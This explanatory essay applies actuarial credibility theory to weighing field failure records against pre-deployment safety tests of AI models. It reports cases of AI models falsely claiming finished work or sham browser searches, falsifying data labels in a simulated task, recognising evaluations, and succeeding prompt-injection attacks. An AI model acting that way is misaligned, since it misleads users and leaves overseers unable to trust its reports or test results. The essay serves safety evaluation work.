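# How much evidence from use should revise trust in an AI model's safety tests

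## What safety tests predict and what use reveals

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff and sometimes outside evaluators test how often it behaves harmfully, for example by helping with a crime or claiming to have finished work it never did. After release, some of these failures turn up in real conversations. The evidence from tests and from use rarely agrees exactly. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, have worked on a similar problem for more than a century, in a field called credibility theory.

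Suppose tests predict that a model will falsely report finishing its work 20 times per 100,000 turns (a turn is one reply). In the first 10,000 turns after release, reviewers find five false reports, compared with about two expected at the predicted rate. What should the evaluator now believe?

Five failures in 10,000 turns is a rate of 50 per 100,000, but five events are few to base an estimate on. The excess over the predicted 20 could be luck. If the true rate is 20 and failures occur independently, five or more will occur in 10,000 turns about 5% of the time. That might look suspicious to an evaluator who tracks a single kind of failure, but one who tracks 20 kinds, each with an expected count of two, has roughly a two-in-three chance of seeing such an excess in at least one. The usual 95% interval around a count of five runs from about 16 to 117 per 100,000, so the record is compatible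 with both the original prediction and a rate nearly six times as high.

### A rate per unit of use

Tests and use both provide evidence about a model's failure rate, which is the number of failures of a named kind divided by the amount of use in which such a failure could have occurred. Actuaries call that amount of use the exposure. The textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* measures exposure in car-years, so one car insured for a year counts the same as two cars insured for six months each. For an AI model, the unit is a conversation, a turn or a task. The pre-deployment estimate is the failure rate in actual use predicted from tests run before release. The field record consists of the failures people observe in actual use and the exposure in which they observed them, because a rate can't be calculated from a count of failures alone.

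The choice of exposure can change a failure rate substantially. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes "calculator hacking" in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This can't happen in a turn where the model has no browser. If a browser is available in one turn in ten, 20 failures per 100,000 turns become 200 per 100,000 turns with a browser.

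The failure also needs an agreed definition, because people with the same data can otherwise reach opposite verdicts. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates and argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants. The tool's developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups.

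Part of the definition is severity, the amount of harm that one failure does. Actuaries estimate severity separately from how often claims occur, but someone still has to decide how bad an event must be to count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model, describes a test in which staff simulated 54,218 coding tasks and an automated monitor graded them from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged 13.62% of tasks at level 1 or 2, and 0.063% (34 tasks) at level 3 or above. For the same model and tasks, counting from level 1 gives a rate more than 200 times higher than counting from level 3.

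Most safety tests do not produce a rate of this kind at all. A common type, which OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models went wrong. OpenAI warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic. How badly they would mislead someone who read them as rates is clear from the figures that Williams and colleagues give for GPT-5.4:

| Kind of failure | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 turns in use |
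|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The hard-prompt percentage is about 60 times the rate in use for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence, so no single factor would convert one into the other.

Williams and colleagues tried to convert the scores by using history. For each kind of failure they took three earlier models and fitted a straight line through the logarithms,

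log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*,

where *x* is the failure rate on hard prompts and *q* the rate in use. They then put GPT-5.4's score into the line and read off a forecast. Sexual content shows how fragile this is. The three earlier models had failed on 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9% of the hard prompts, and their rates in use were 69.4, 53.0 and 88.7 per 100,000. The model with the worst score had the best record in use, so the line slopes downwards, with *α* close to −1. GPT-5.4 then scored worse than any of them, and the line duly forecast a low rate, 53.9, about half of what followed. With two parameters and three data points, the fit had little chance of telling a real relation from an accident.

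Red-team results come from deliberate attacks on the model, so they don't show how often attacks occur in use. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI reports an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent (repeated attacks on the same weakness probably are not), that would be about 0.6% per attempt. If one turn in 100 contained such an attack, about 6 attacks would succeed per 100,000 turns. If one turn in 10,000 did, the rate would be about 0.06 per 100,000.

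A test that starts from ordinary use avoids most of this. Williams and colleagues took recent conversations with an older model, removed the last reply, had the unreleased model write a new one, and counted the failures. This gives a rate in failures per turn, with no conversion needed. The same automated grader can then run on real traffic after release, so a mismatch can't be due to a change in how failures are defined. OpenAI also estimated rates this way before releasing GPT-5.5, separately from its hard-prompt scores. The method can't measure rates below about one failure in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The predicted rate in the opening example, one in 5,000, is well above that limit.

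### The insurer's version of the problem

An insurer faces the evaluator's problem with every new customer. The company knows the claim rate for the driver's class, based on many similar drivers, and the driver's own record, which is short and usually shows no claims. Bailey and Simon's *An Actuarial Note on the Credibility of Experience* (1959) measured how much weight to give such a record. Their largest class covered more than three million car-years in Canada, all of it pleasure driving with no male driver under 25. Drivers with at least one claim-free year went on to have 4.6% fewer claims than the class average, relative to premiums, and those with at least three such years had 8.0% fewer. One claim-free year therefore received a weight of 0.046, and the class rate received the remaining 0.954.

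The weight on the individual's own record is the credibility weight, *Z*, and the other source gets 1 − *Z*. In the opening case, any average of this kind falls between 20 and 50 per 100,000, and the argument is about where in that range it should fall.

Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Credibility Procedures* (2013), defines terms for the two bodies of data. "Subject experience" is a specific set of data drawn from the experience under consideration to predict the quantity of interest. "Relevant experience" is sets of data that include data other than the subject experience and that, in the actuary's judgment, help predict the same quantity. For an AI model, the quantity is the failure rate in use, the field record is the subject experience, and the pre-deployment tests are the relevant experience. The previous model's field record could also be relevant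 experience. Published work has already applied actuarial methods of this kind to liability for self-driving cars. Applying them to the safety tests of language models appears to be new, so the use of these terms here extends the standard and does not carry its authority.

In the useful part of its standard, the Actuarial Standards Board tells actuaries to choose relevant experience whose characteristics resemble those of the subject, including demographics, coverage, frequency and severity. If the experience does not resemble the subject and cannot be adjusted to do so, "it should not be used". A raw score on hard prompts plainly fails this comparison. The straight-line fit was an attempt at adjustment, but it worked poorly for sexual content. Simulated deployment starts with data much closer to the subject, although it replays people's conversations with an older model, and people may bring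 different requests to a new one.

The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a safety test is more like a driving examination than a class rate. A class rate comes from other drivers on real roads, and this driver may not be typical of them. The safety test is run on the model in question, but under artificial conditions, so the model's behaviour there may not carry over to use. The evaluator needs to know the usual size of the test-to-field gap, which is the difference between the rate that tests predicted and the true rate in use, and cannot learn this from one model's test results.

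### What "trust" runs together

Someone who asks whether to keep trusting a safety test after a bad first month could be asking several different questions, and the five failures are much more relevant to some of them than to others.

The narrowest question is how often this model fails in this way. Its record in use is direct evidence of that rate, and credibility theory was developed to weigh such evidence.

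One surprise in one category is very weak evidence about whether the test method forecasts well from one model to the next, because it cannot separate a biased method from bad luck. Williams and colleagues judged their simulations on 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates, covering 20 kinds of failure in each of three releases. Patterns across such pairs can provide evidence that no single pair does. If the categories are independent, an unbiased method would have about a 2% chance of underestimating the rates in 15 or more of 20 categories, so that result would suggest bias even if each gap looked trivial on its own. An evaluator who saw it would have reason to raise the estimates for the remaining categories and to expect the next model's tests to underestimate its failure rates too.

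A test may also measure the wrong thing. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. That figure is a precise measure of behaviour in the simulation, but Apollo also found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in its written reasoning, in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. OpenAI reports that Apollo concluded from this, and from its short testing window, that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Another 90,000 runs would only have made the figure more precise, and it might still describe how the model acts when it suspects a test.

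The evaluator should resolve this doubt before any averaging, because *Z* divides the weight between two estimates of the same quantity. If the test estimated a different quantity, giving it less weight does not fix the problem, and the Board's rule is to adjust dissimilar data or leave it out. In the opening case, the evaluator should read the five failures before counting them. If they are ordinary failures of the kind the test contained, the rate should be revised. If all five came from long autonomous tasks and the test contained only short chats, the forecast of 20 per 100,000 did not cover that use.

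Evidence from use can begin to arrive before a model's public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, argues that the risk also begins inside the company. Employees can misuse a model, thieves can steal it, and an autonomous agent could sabotage research long before release. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. That early use can also produce a field record. Williams and colleagues, for example, could draw on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that the existing evaluations had not captured, and that the company paused access.

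Employees of an AI company don't represent the public, though. OpenAI treats its simulation of internal coding work as a signal about risk inside the company, but not as a direct measure of safety outside it, because the two kinds of use differ. In the actuaries' terms, a record of internal use is subject experience for judging how the model behaves with employees, but only relevant experience for judging how it will behave with customers. For that second purpose, the record has to resemble customers' use or be adjusted until it does, like any benchmark.

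## How the credibility formula weighs field evidence

An evaluator who has good reason to think that the tests and the field record estimate the same failure rate still has to choose *Z*. For most of the twentieth century insurers used a rule called limited fluctuation credibility, which sets the number of failures a record must contain before it can replace all other evidence. In the 1960s the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann derived a formula that instead compares the likely errors of the two sources, and this formula suits safety tests much better. The older rule is still worth explaining because people rely on the same idea whenever they say that a handful of incidents is too few to count.

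### How many failures make a record dependable

In *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary* (1914), Mowbray worked out how many workers an insurer had to observe before it could set accident premiums from their record alone. Mowbray called a premium "dependable" if it had a high probability, fixed in advance, of lying within a chosen distance of the true one.

For rare and independent failures the calculation is short. Their number follows, near enough, a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. So if a given exposure produces *N* failures on average, the actual count has a standard deviation of √*N*. Suppose the evaluator wants the count to fall within a fraction *r* of *N* with probability *P*. (Textbooks usually write *k* for this fraction, but here *k* always means the credibility constant.) When *N* is large the Poisson distribution is close to the normal one,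 and a normal variable has probability *P* of falling within *y* standard deviations of its mean, where *y* is 1.645 for a *P* of 90% and 1.960 for 95%. The requirement is therefore

*rN* = *y*√*N*, which gives *N* = (*y*/*r*)².

For 5% accuracy at 90% confidence, *N* is (1.645/0.05)², or 1,082 failures. At 95% confidence it is 1,537. Actuaries call *N* the standard for full credibility. A record that reaches it gets a *Z* of 1, and the other evidence gets no weight. Mahler and Dean (2001) write in *Credibility*, a chapter of an actuarial textbook, that 1,082 is the figure in common use. They add that the choice of accuracy and confidence is a judgement, and that for recurring problems someone may have made it several decades ago.

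The standard is a number of failures, so rarer failures require more exposure. Mowbray used a table in which 5.52% of workers suffered a temporary disability each year and 0.06% died. To estimate these rates within 10% at 90% confidence, an insurer had to observe 4,605 workers for disability and 448,264 for deaths. In the opening case, 1,082 failures at the predicted rate would take about 5.4 million turns.

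Most records fall short of the standard, and for these actuaries use a square-root rule. It shrinks the record's contribution until chance can move the revised estimate no more than it would at full credibility. The variance of an observed failure rate is inversely proportional to *N*, and multiplying the rate by *Z* multiplies its variance by *Z*². If *N*₀ is the full standard, the two variances match when *Z*²/*N* = 1/*N*₀, so

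*Z* = √(*N*/*N*₀).

In the opening case, two failures were expected, so *Z* is the square root of 2/1,082, or 0.043. The revised rate is 21.3 per 100,000, so the five observed failures barely change the estimate. Using the observed count instead would give a *Z* of 0.068 and a rate of 22.0. Mahler and Dean prefer the expected count but accept the observed one where nothing better is available. Mowbray had already met this difficulty, since the calculation requires the true accident rate, which is what the insurer is trying to find.

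The rule makes sense in insurance, because customers dislike premiums that fluctuate for no reason and an insurer with many policies can wait for better data. It has two serious faults when applied to safety tests.

The formula does not account for how good the tests were. The derivation in *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* assumes that the variance of the other estimate is zero or negligible. The evaluator in the opening case would get a *Z* of 0.043 whether the prediction came from a method that had been within 10% on every earlier model or from a colleague's guess.

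The rule also requires far more failures than a safety team will normally have. Williams and colleagues graded about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, one reply in each. In a sample of that size, a failure with a rate of 20 per 100,000 would appear about 65 times per release, which gives a *Z* of only 0.25. Even the loosest standard that Mahler and Dean tabulate, 30% accuracy at 80% confidence, requires 18 failures, or 90,000 turns in the opening case. If a team waited for a thousand harmful failures, as an insurer can wait for a thousand claims, an earlier revision might have prevented most of the harm.

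### Bühlmann's derivation

American actuaries had a second formula, *Z* = *V*/(*V* + *k*), where *V* is the volume of business behind the record. It worked well in practice, and by the 1960s several people had tried to derive it from general principles. In *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967), Bühlmann gave a proof that requires only that the distributions involved have means and variances, whatever their shape.

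Mahler and Dean illustrate the idea behind the formula with an imaginary bag of 100 dice, of which 60 have four sides, 30 have six and 10 have eight. Someone draws a die in secret, rolls it and announces the result, and a player has to estimate the next roll of the same die. Before any roll, the best estimate is 3, the average over the whole bag. How far the player should then move from 3 depends on two variances. The first, which actuaries call the expected value of the process variance, measures how much rolls of a single die scatter around that die's own average. Averaged over the bag, it is 2.15. The second, the variance of the hypothetical means, measures how much the dice differ in their averages (2.5, 3.5 and 4.5), and it is 0.45. If every die had six sides, the second variance would be zero, and the player should keep estimating the bag's average after any number of rolls.

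For a safety test, the bag contains all the cases in which the same test method predicted the same failure rate, *μ*. The model's true failure rate in use, *λ*, varies from case to case, and its variance around *μ*, written *v*, measures how far such predictions usually miss. Each turn counts as 1 if it is a failure and 0 otherwise, and *s* is the average variance of a single turn's outcome. The evaluator observes *n* turns and finds a failure rate *X*. If turns are independent, *X* varies around the true rate with variance *s*/*n*.

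Bühlmann looked for the values of *a* and *b* that minimize the average squared error of the estimate *a* + *bX*. *Topics in Credibility Theory* (Dean, 2005) gives the full algebra, which reduces to four steps.

1. Split the error into two parts: *a* + *bX* − *λ* = *b*(*X* − *λ*) + [*a* − (1 − *b*)*λ*]. The first part comes from chance in the record, and the second depends only on the true rate.
2. Square this and take the average. The cross term vanishes, because for any given true rate the chance error *X* − *λ* averages zero. The first part contributes *b*²*s*/*n*.
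3. Choose *a*. It appears only in the second part, which is smallest when *a* = (1 − *b*)*μ*. The second part then contributes (1 − *b*)²*v*.
4. Choose *b* to minimise *b*²*s*/*n* + (1 − *b*)²*v*. Setting the derivative to zero gives *bs*/*n* = (1 − *b*)*v*, and so *b* = *n*/(*n* + *s*/*v*).

The estimate is therefore *bX* + (1 − *b*)*μ*, a weighted average of the observed and predicted rates, although nobody assumed at the start that the weights would add up to one. The weight on the record is

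*Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*), with *k* = *s*/*v*.

When the exposure *n* equals *k*, *Z* is one half and the two sources count equally. *Z* approaches 1 as the record grows but never reaches it, so the tests lose weight gradually but always keep some. Substituting the best *b* back into step 4 gives the average squared error that remains, (1 − *Z*)*v*. A record with a *Z* of two thirds therefore removes two thirds of the variance that the tests left.

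Mahler and Dean list the conditions behind the formula. One is that the prediction must be right on average over the bag, so the evaluator has to correct any known bias in *μ* before averaging. Another is that the true rate must stay the same while the record accumulates, and model updates can change it. The simple form treats each turn as one observation of a single rate, so records that mix several kinds of use, with different exposure in each, need an extended version of the formula.

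A more basic objection is that the new model is not a random draw from a population. Mahler and Dean insist that the insured driver must be one, but developers build a frontier model to differ from its predecessors. The evaluator has to decide which past predictions are comparable, and a broad selection may give a different value of *v* than a narrow one. One reply is that *v* can represent the evaluator's own uncertainty about the prediction, estimated mainly from past misses. This is a reasonable use of the formula, but it makes *Z* partly a matter of judgement, and an evaluator should say so when reporting it.

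### Tests as an earlier record

Bühlmann's estimate is the best one that is a straight-line function of the observed rate. A full Bayesian calculation starts from a complete probability distribution for the true rate (the prior), updates it on the record and takes the mean of the updated distribution. That mean needn't be a straight-line function of the observed rate. The two estimates agree exactly in one convenient case for rare failures.

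Suppose the prior is a gamma distribution, a flexible family for quantities that can't be negative. Its density is proportional to *λ*^(*f* − 1) *e*^(−*tλ*), with a mean of *f*/*t* and a variance of *f*/*t*². If the record contains *x* failures in *n* turns, the Poisson probability of that count is proportional to *λ*^*x* *e*^(−*nλ*). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions, and the product has the same form as the prior, with *f* + *x* in place of *f* and *t* + *n* in place of *t*. The revised rate is its mean,

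(*f* + *x*)/(*t* + *n*).

This is both Bühlmann's weighted average and the rate an evaluator would calculate after adding the new record to an earlier one containing *f* failures in *t* turns. For Poisson counts, the average variance per turn equals the average rate, *f*/*t*. Dividing that by the variance of the prior, *f*/*t*², gives *k* = *t*, so the credibility constant is the number of turns that the tests are worth. With priors of other shapes, the weighted average is only an approximation, and in some safety cases a poor one.

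It is hard to say directly how many turns a test is worth. Most people will find it easier to say how far off the prediction might be. Let CV (the coefficient of variation) be the standard deviation of the true rate around the prediction, divided by the prediction. Then *v* = (CV × *μ*)², and since *s* is very nearly *μ* when failures are rare, *k* = 1/(*μ* × CV²). Putting this into the formula and multiplying top and bottom by *μ* gives

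*Z* = *m*/(*m* + 1/CV²),

where *m* = *nμ* is the number of failures that the tests led one to expect in the record.

This version of the formula is the most useful for safety work because it doesn't use the number of turns directly. The weight given to a record of 10,000 turns depends on how many failures the tests predicted for it. The number of failures that actually occurred doesn't affect *Z* either. The five failures in the opening case change the observed rate but not the weight, so an evaluator could have set the weight before reading any reports. Evaluators probably should do so, since it is tempting to find reasons to give a record less weight after seeing that it is unwelcome.

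### The opening case worked through

A CV of 1 means that the typical miss is as large as the prediction itself. A gamma prior with this CV and a mean of 20 per 100,000 puts 95% of the probability between about 0.5 and 74 per 100,000. If the errors are instead normal on a logarithmic scale, a CV of 1 corresponds to a typical miss by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly modest doubt compared with the forecasts Williams and colleagues made from simulated deployment, which generally came within a factor of two to five of the rate in use.

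The constant *k* is then 1/0.0002, or 5,000, the number of turns in which the tests predict one failure. The record contains 10,000 turns, so *Z* is 10,000/15,000, or two thirds. The revised rate is two thirds of the record's 50 failures per 100,000 turns plus one third of the tests' 20, which is 40 per 100,000. Pooling the failures gives the same answer. The tests count as one failure in 5,000 turns and the record adds five in 10,000, so the total is six in 15,000, or 40 per 100,000.

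The gamma distribution also shows how much uncertainty remains. The 95% range for the true rate is now about 15 to 78 per 100,000, narrower than the 16 to 117 from the record alone. The probability that the true rate is at or below the predicted 20 has fallen from 63% to about 8%. The original prediction is still possible, but an evaluator who keeps quoting it is probably understating the true rate.

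Everything depends on the CV, as the same record shows when the evaluator starts with more or less confidence in the tests:

| CV of the prediction | *k*, in turns | *Z* | Revised rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80,000 | 0.11 | 23.3 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 0.33 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.67 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 1,250 | 0.89 | 46.7 |

Bühlmann's formula would give the square-root rule's weight of 0.043 only if the CV were about 0.15. Anyone who dismisses the five failures as too few to matter is therefore implicitly claiming that the tests predict rates in use to within about 15%. Some tests may be that accurate, but the claim needs evidence, and the square-root rule leaves it unstated. The two methods differ even more for a larger record. With 65 expected failures and a CV of 1, Bühlmann's *Z* is 0.98, compared with 0.25 under the square-root rule.

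Dean describes three ways to choose *k*. An actuary can use judgement, take the value that would have worked best in earlier applications, or estimate the two variances from data. Bühlmann wrote that nobody had yet attacked the problem of estimating them, but actuaries have since developed standard methods. The formula minimises the error only if the two variances are the true ones, so an estimated *k* may not minimise it. The extra error is often tolerable. In the opening case, doubling *k* gives a revised rate of 35 and halving it gives 44, and these rates are closer to each other than either is to the original 20.

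Clustered failures can distort the calculation more. If one user kept retrying a task and got a false report each time, five failures may amount to little more than one piece of evidence. If failures always came in batches of five, the variance of the count would be five times its mean, and *k* would rise from 5,000 to 25,000 turns. *Z* would then fall to 0.29, and the revised rate would be 28.6 instead of 40. An evaluator should check how many separate users and tasks produced the failures before applying the formula.

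Dean points out that squared error gives a miss of 2 the same weight whether the true rate is 100 or 0.1, although the estimate is useless in the second case, and suggests minimising percentage errors or working with logarithms when rates vary widely. Squared error also treats an underestimate as exactly as bad as an equal overestimate, which few people would accept for a dangerous failure. It seems better to allow for the greater harm of underestimates after the averaging. In the opening case, there is about a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 70 per 100,000, so a cautious evaluator can plan for 70 while still reporting 40 as the best estimate. Raising *Z* for safety would be a mistake, because it lowers the estimate whenever the record looks better than the tests.

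### When a larger test stops helping

A developer who wants the pre-deployment estimate to carry more weight might run a bigger test. Whether this works depends on why the prediction could be wrong. Testers see a limited number of failures, so chance affects the rate they measure. Test conditions also differ from real use, so even an endless test would settle on a rate somewhat different from the true one. Both errors contribute to the test-to-field gap, but more testing reduces only the first. If they are independent, their variances add, and approximately

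CV² = 1/*T* + *g*²,

where *T* is the number of failures seen in the test and *g* is the relative size of the error that would remain after an endless test.

Suppose the prediction of 20 per 100,000 came from a simulation of 100,000 turns that produced 20 failures, and the developer then repeats it with ten times and a hundred times as many turns, finding the same rate each time. For the opening record, with its two expected failures, *Z* changes as follows:

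| Simulated turns | Failures seen in the test | *Z* if *g* = 0 | *Z* if *g* = 0.25 | *Z* if *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.091 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 1 million | 200 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| 10 million | 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

If the simulation reproduced real use perfectly, every extra test turn would add useful evidence, and ten million turns would rightly leave five field failures with little weight. If test conditions alone can make the prediction wrong by 100%, increasing the test from 100,000 turns to ten million changes *Z* by only about 0.01. The lasting error from test conditions exceeds the sampling error once *T* exceeds 1/*g*², which is 16 failures for a *g* of 0.25 and one failure for a *g* of 1.

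The formula's main practical lesson is that a simulated turn can be much less informative about real use than a real one. An evaluator with 200 failures in a million simulated turns and five in 10,000 real ones might miss this and pool them, getting 205 failures in 1.01 million turns, or 20.3 per 100,000. Pooling sets *g* to zero, which treats both kinds of turn as equally informative. With a *g* of 1, the million simulated turns are only as informative as about 5,000 real ones.

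Evidence from simulated deployment suggests that *g* is often the larger problem. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently when the model used them. Repeating the simulation would reproduce those differences. A developer who wants a lower *Z* would therefore do better to make the test more realistic, or to show that the test's predictions for earlier releases were close, than to enlarge the sample. A larger sample can still help, for example by revealing rare failures that a smaller one would miss.

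### A predictor that gives its prior two observations

*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, entered in a forecasting competition, that uses the same arithmetic to estimate the probability that an AI system will succeed on an item of a new benchmark. The program uses at most 31 of that system's outcomes on the benchmark and a starting estimate, which the team fitted from about 17.7 million responses to other benchmarks.

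The outcomes are successes and failures, with rates often near a half, so the team used a beta distribution, which plays the same role for proportions as the gamma does for rare counts. They gave the prior the weight of two observations. After *n* outcomes, the observed success rate gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + 2), which is Bühlmann's formula with *k* = 2. Two outcomes count as much as the starting estimate from all 17.7 million responses, and after 31 outcomes that estimate keeps only 6% of the weight.

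The competition scored each prediction by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It averaged these scores over budgets of 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 outcomes, with half weight for the first and last. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The program scored 0.188 in its one online run, about 25% below that.

Ergun and colleagues also replayed 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks, each with eight random splits of the items, and changed only the prior. The average score, where lower is better, was 0.200 with a strength of two. It rose to 0.208 at a strength of a half, 0.209 at eight and 0.229 at 32, so trusting the old benchmarks too much hurt the score more than trusting them too little. Because the team had already used these pairs during development, the results are weaker evidence for the exact value of two than for the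 general pattern. More surprisingly, a flat starting estimate of 0.5 did slightly better than the fitted one, scoring 0.1996 against 0.2003. The millions of responses (an enormous *T*) had fixed the average success rate on old benchmarks very precisely, but success rates differ so much between benchmarks (a large *g*) that this precision was almost no help.

But an evaluator of rare failures shouldn't copy the number two. Suppose the tests predict 20 failures per 100,000 turns and the first failure in use arrives within 100 turns. A prior worth two turns would put the revised rate at about 980 per 100,000, while the prior worth 5,000 turns would put it at 39. The two priors are closer in strength than their sizes suggest, because two observations with a success rate near a half contain about one expected failure, as do 5,000 turns at the predicted rate. An evaluator who borrows a prior's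 strength from another setting should therefore convert it into expected failures first.

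## How far tests have missed the failure rates seen in use

The CV of 1 in the opening case was an assumption. Measuring a CV requires past predictions and the rates that followed them, such as the 60 pairs that Williams and colleagues collected for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Their results make a CV of 1 look reasonable, perhaps a little pessimistic, though a single very bad forecast can greatly change the measured CV.

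### How OpenAI made and checked the forecasts

Williams and colleagues simulated deployments by drawing user turns at random from ChatGPT traffic and regenerating one reply in each conversation. They regenerated only one because simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in early trials. The sample excluded business accounts, the coding tool Codex, software that calls the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore apply only to ordinary chat by some ChatGPT users.

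The 1.3 million conversations include about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI could not have used these revised forecasts to decide on the release.

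Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two methods that take less work. One was the straight-line fit that turns scores on hard prompts into rates, which was possible for nine of the content categories. The other was to assume that each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model. This requires no new testing, so a test that predicts no better adds little to what the developer already knew.

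### Better on direction than on size

A developer may first want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Across three releases, the failure rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases in the nine content categories. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%). Over all 20 categories, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases with a change that large.

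The gap between the methods is real but rests on few cases. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model had scored zero failures, so the test predicted no change and Williams and colleagues counted that prediction as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the hard prompts in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, which is little better than chance.

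Williams and colleagues measure the size of an error by dividing the larger of the forecast and realised rates by the smaller, so forecasts of half and double the realised rate both count as an error of 2. By this measure, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5. Across the 60 pairs, the correlation between forecast and realised rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because GPT-5.4's realised rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 turns, and any method that can distinguish common failures from rare ones will produce a high correlation over such a range.

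The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, the sham browser searches that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Over 10,000 turns, the forecast implied 0.17 cases and the true rate three or four. GPT-5.2 had already shown this failure 11 times per 100,000 turns, so assuming no change would have given a rate too low by a factor of only 3.2. Williams and colleagues accept that errors as large as the simulation's limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

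The team could not forecast failures that nobody had thought of, so it also ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour. It found in retrospect that this search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour. A similar search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. If the search reliably detects anything that appears ten times, this result rules out new failures more common than about 3 per 100,000 turns.

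### The previous model's rate as a rival forecast

For the formal comparison Williams and colleagues used a score based on likelihood. If a forecast gives a failure rate *p*, and reviewers find *K* failures in *N* turns, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]/*N*,

and lower is better. A forecast scores badly when it makes the observed count very unlikely. The team averaged the difference between two methods over the categories and calculated how often chance alone would favour the simulation at least as strongly:

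| Version of the GPT-5.4 analysis | Chance result, against the previous model's rates | Chance result, against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered on 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation never clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. After the corrections, its average score was slightly worse, although it did better in 11 of the 20 categories.

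The team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Fixing a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates made that baseline stronger. The team also found that someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous model's rate look like a much poorer forecast than it was. Working through the likelihood formula shows that correcting this one figure fully explains why the simulation went from slightly better than the previous model's rate, on average, to slightly worse. Common failures dominate the score, so a comparison over 20 categories can depend on one or two of them. Williams and colleagues say that the remaining advantage over hard prompts should not count as a confirmed result, even though its p-value is below the usual 0.05.

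They defend the method by separating the categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from those that changed less. The simulation had a smaller error than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed more, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. But this split favours the simulation, because the previous rate is by definition close to correct where the rate barely changed and wrong where it changed a lot. An evaluator also doesn't know before release which categories will change. The defence still has some merit, since large changes are the most important for a safety test to catch.

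### Where the errors came from

A simulated forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people ask the new model different things. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Any difference between that simulation and real use comes from the environment, while any difference between simulations of GPT-5.4 on old and new conversations comes from the change in what people asked.

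With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the environmental error came mainly from generating replies with a different version of the software from the one in the live product, which they have since addressed. The two errors were sometimes in opposite directions and partly cancelled, so repairing the environment could make a few forecasts worse.

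An evaluator can measure the environmental error before a release by simulating the model already in use. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and reported in the GPT-5.6 system card a median error of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Sampling noise could explain most of the errors for harmful content, but not several of those for misaligned behaviour. These results are useful evidence about *g*, the part of the error that a larger test would not remove, but they leave out the effect of changing conversations.

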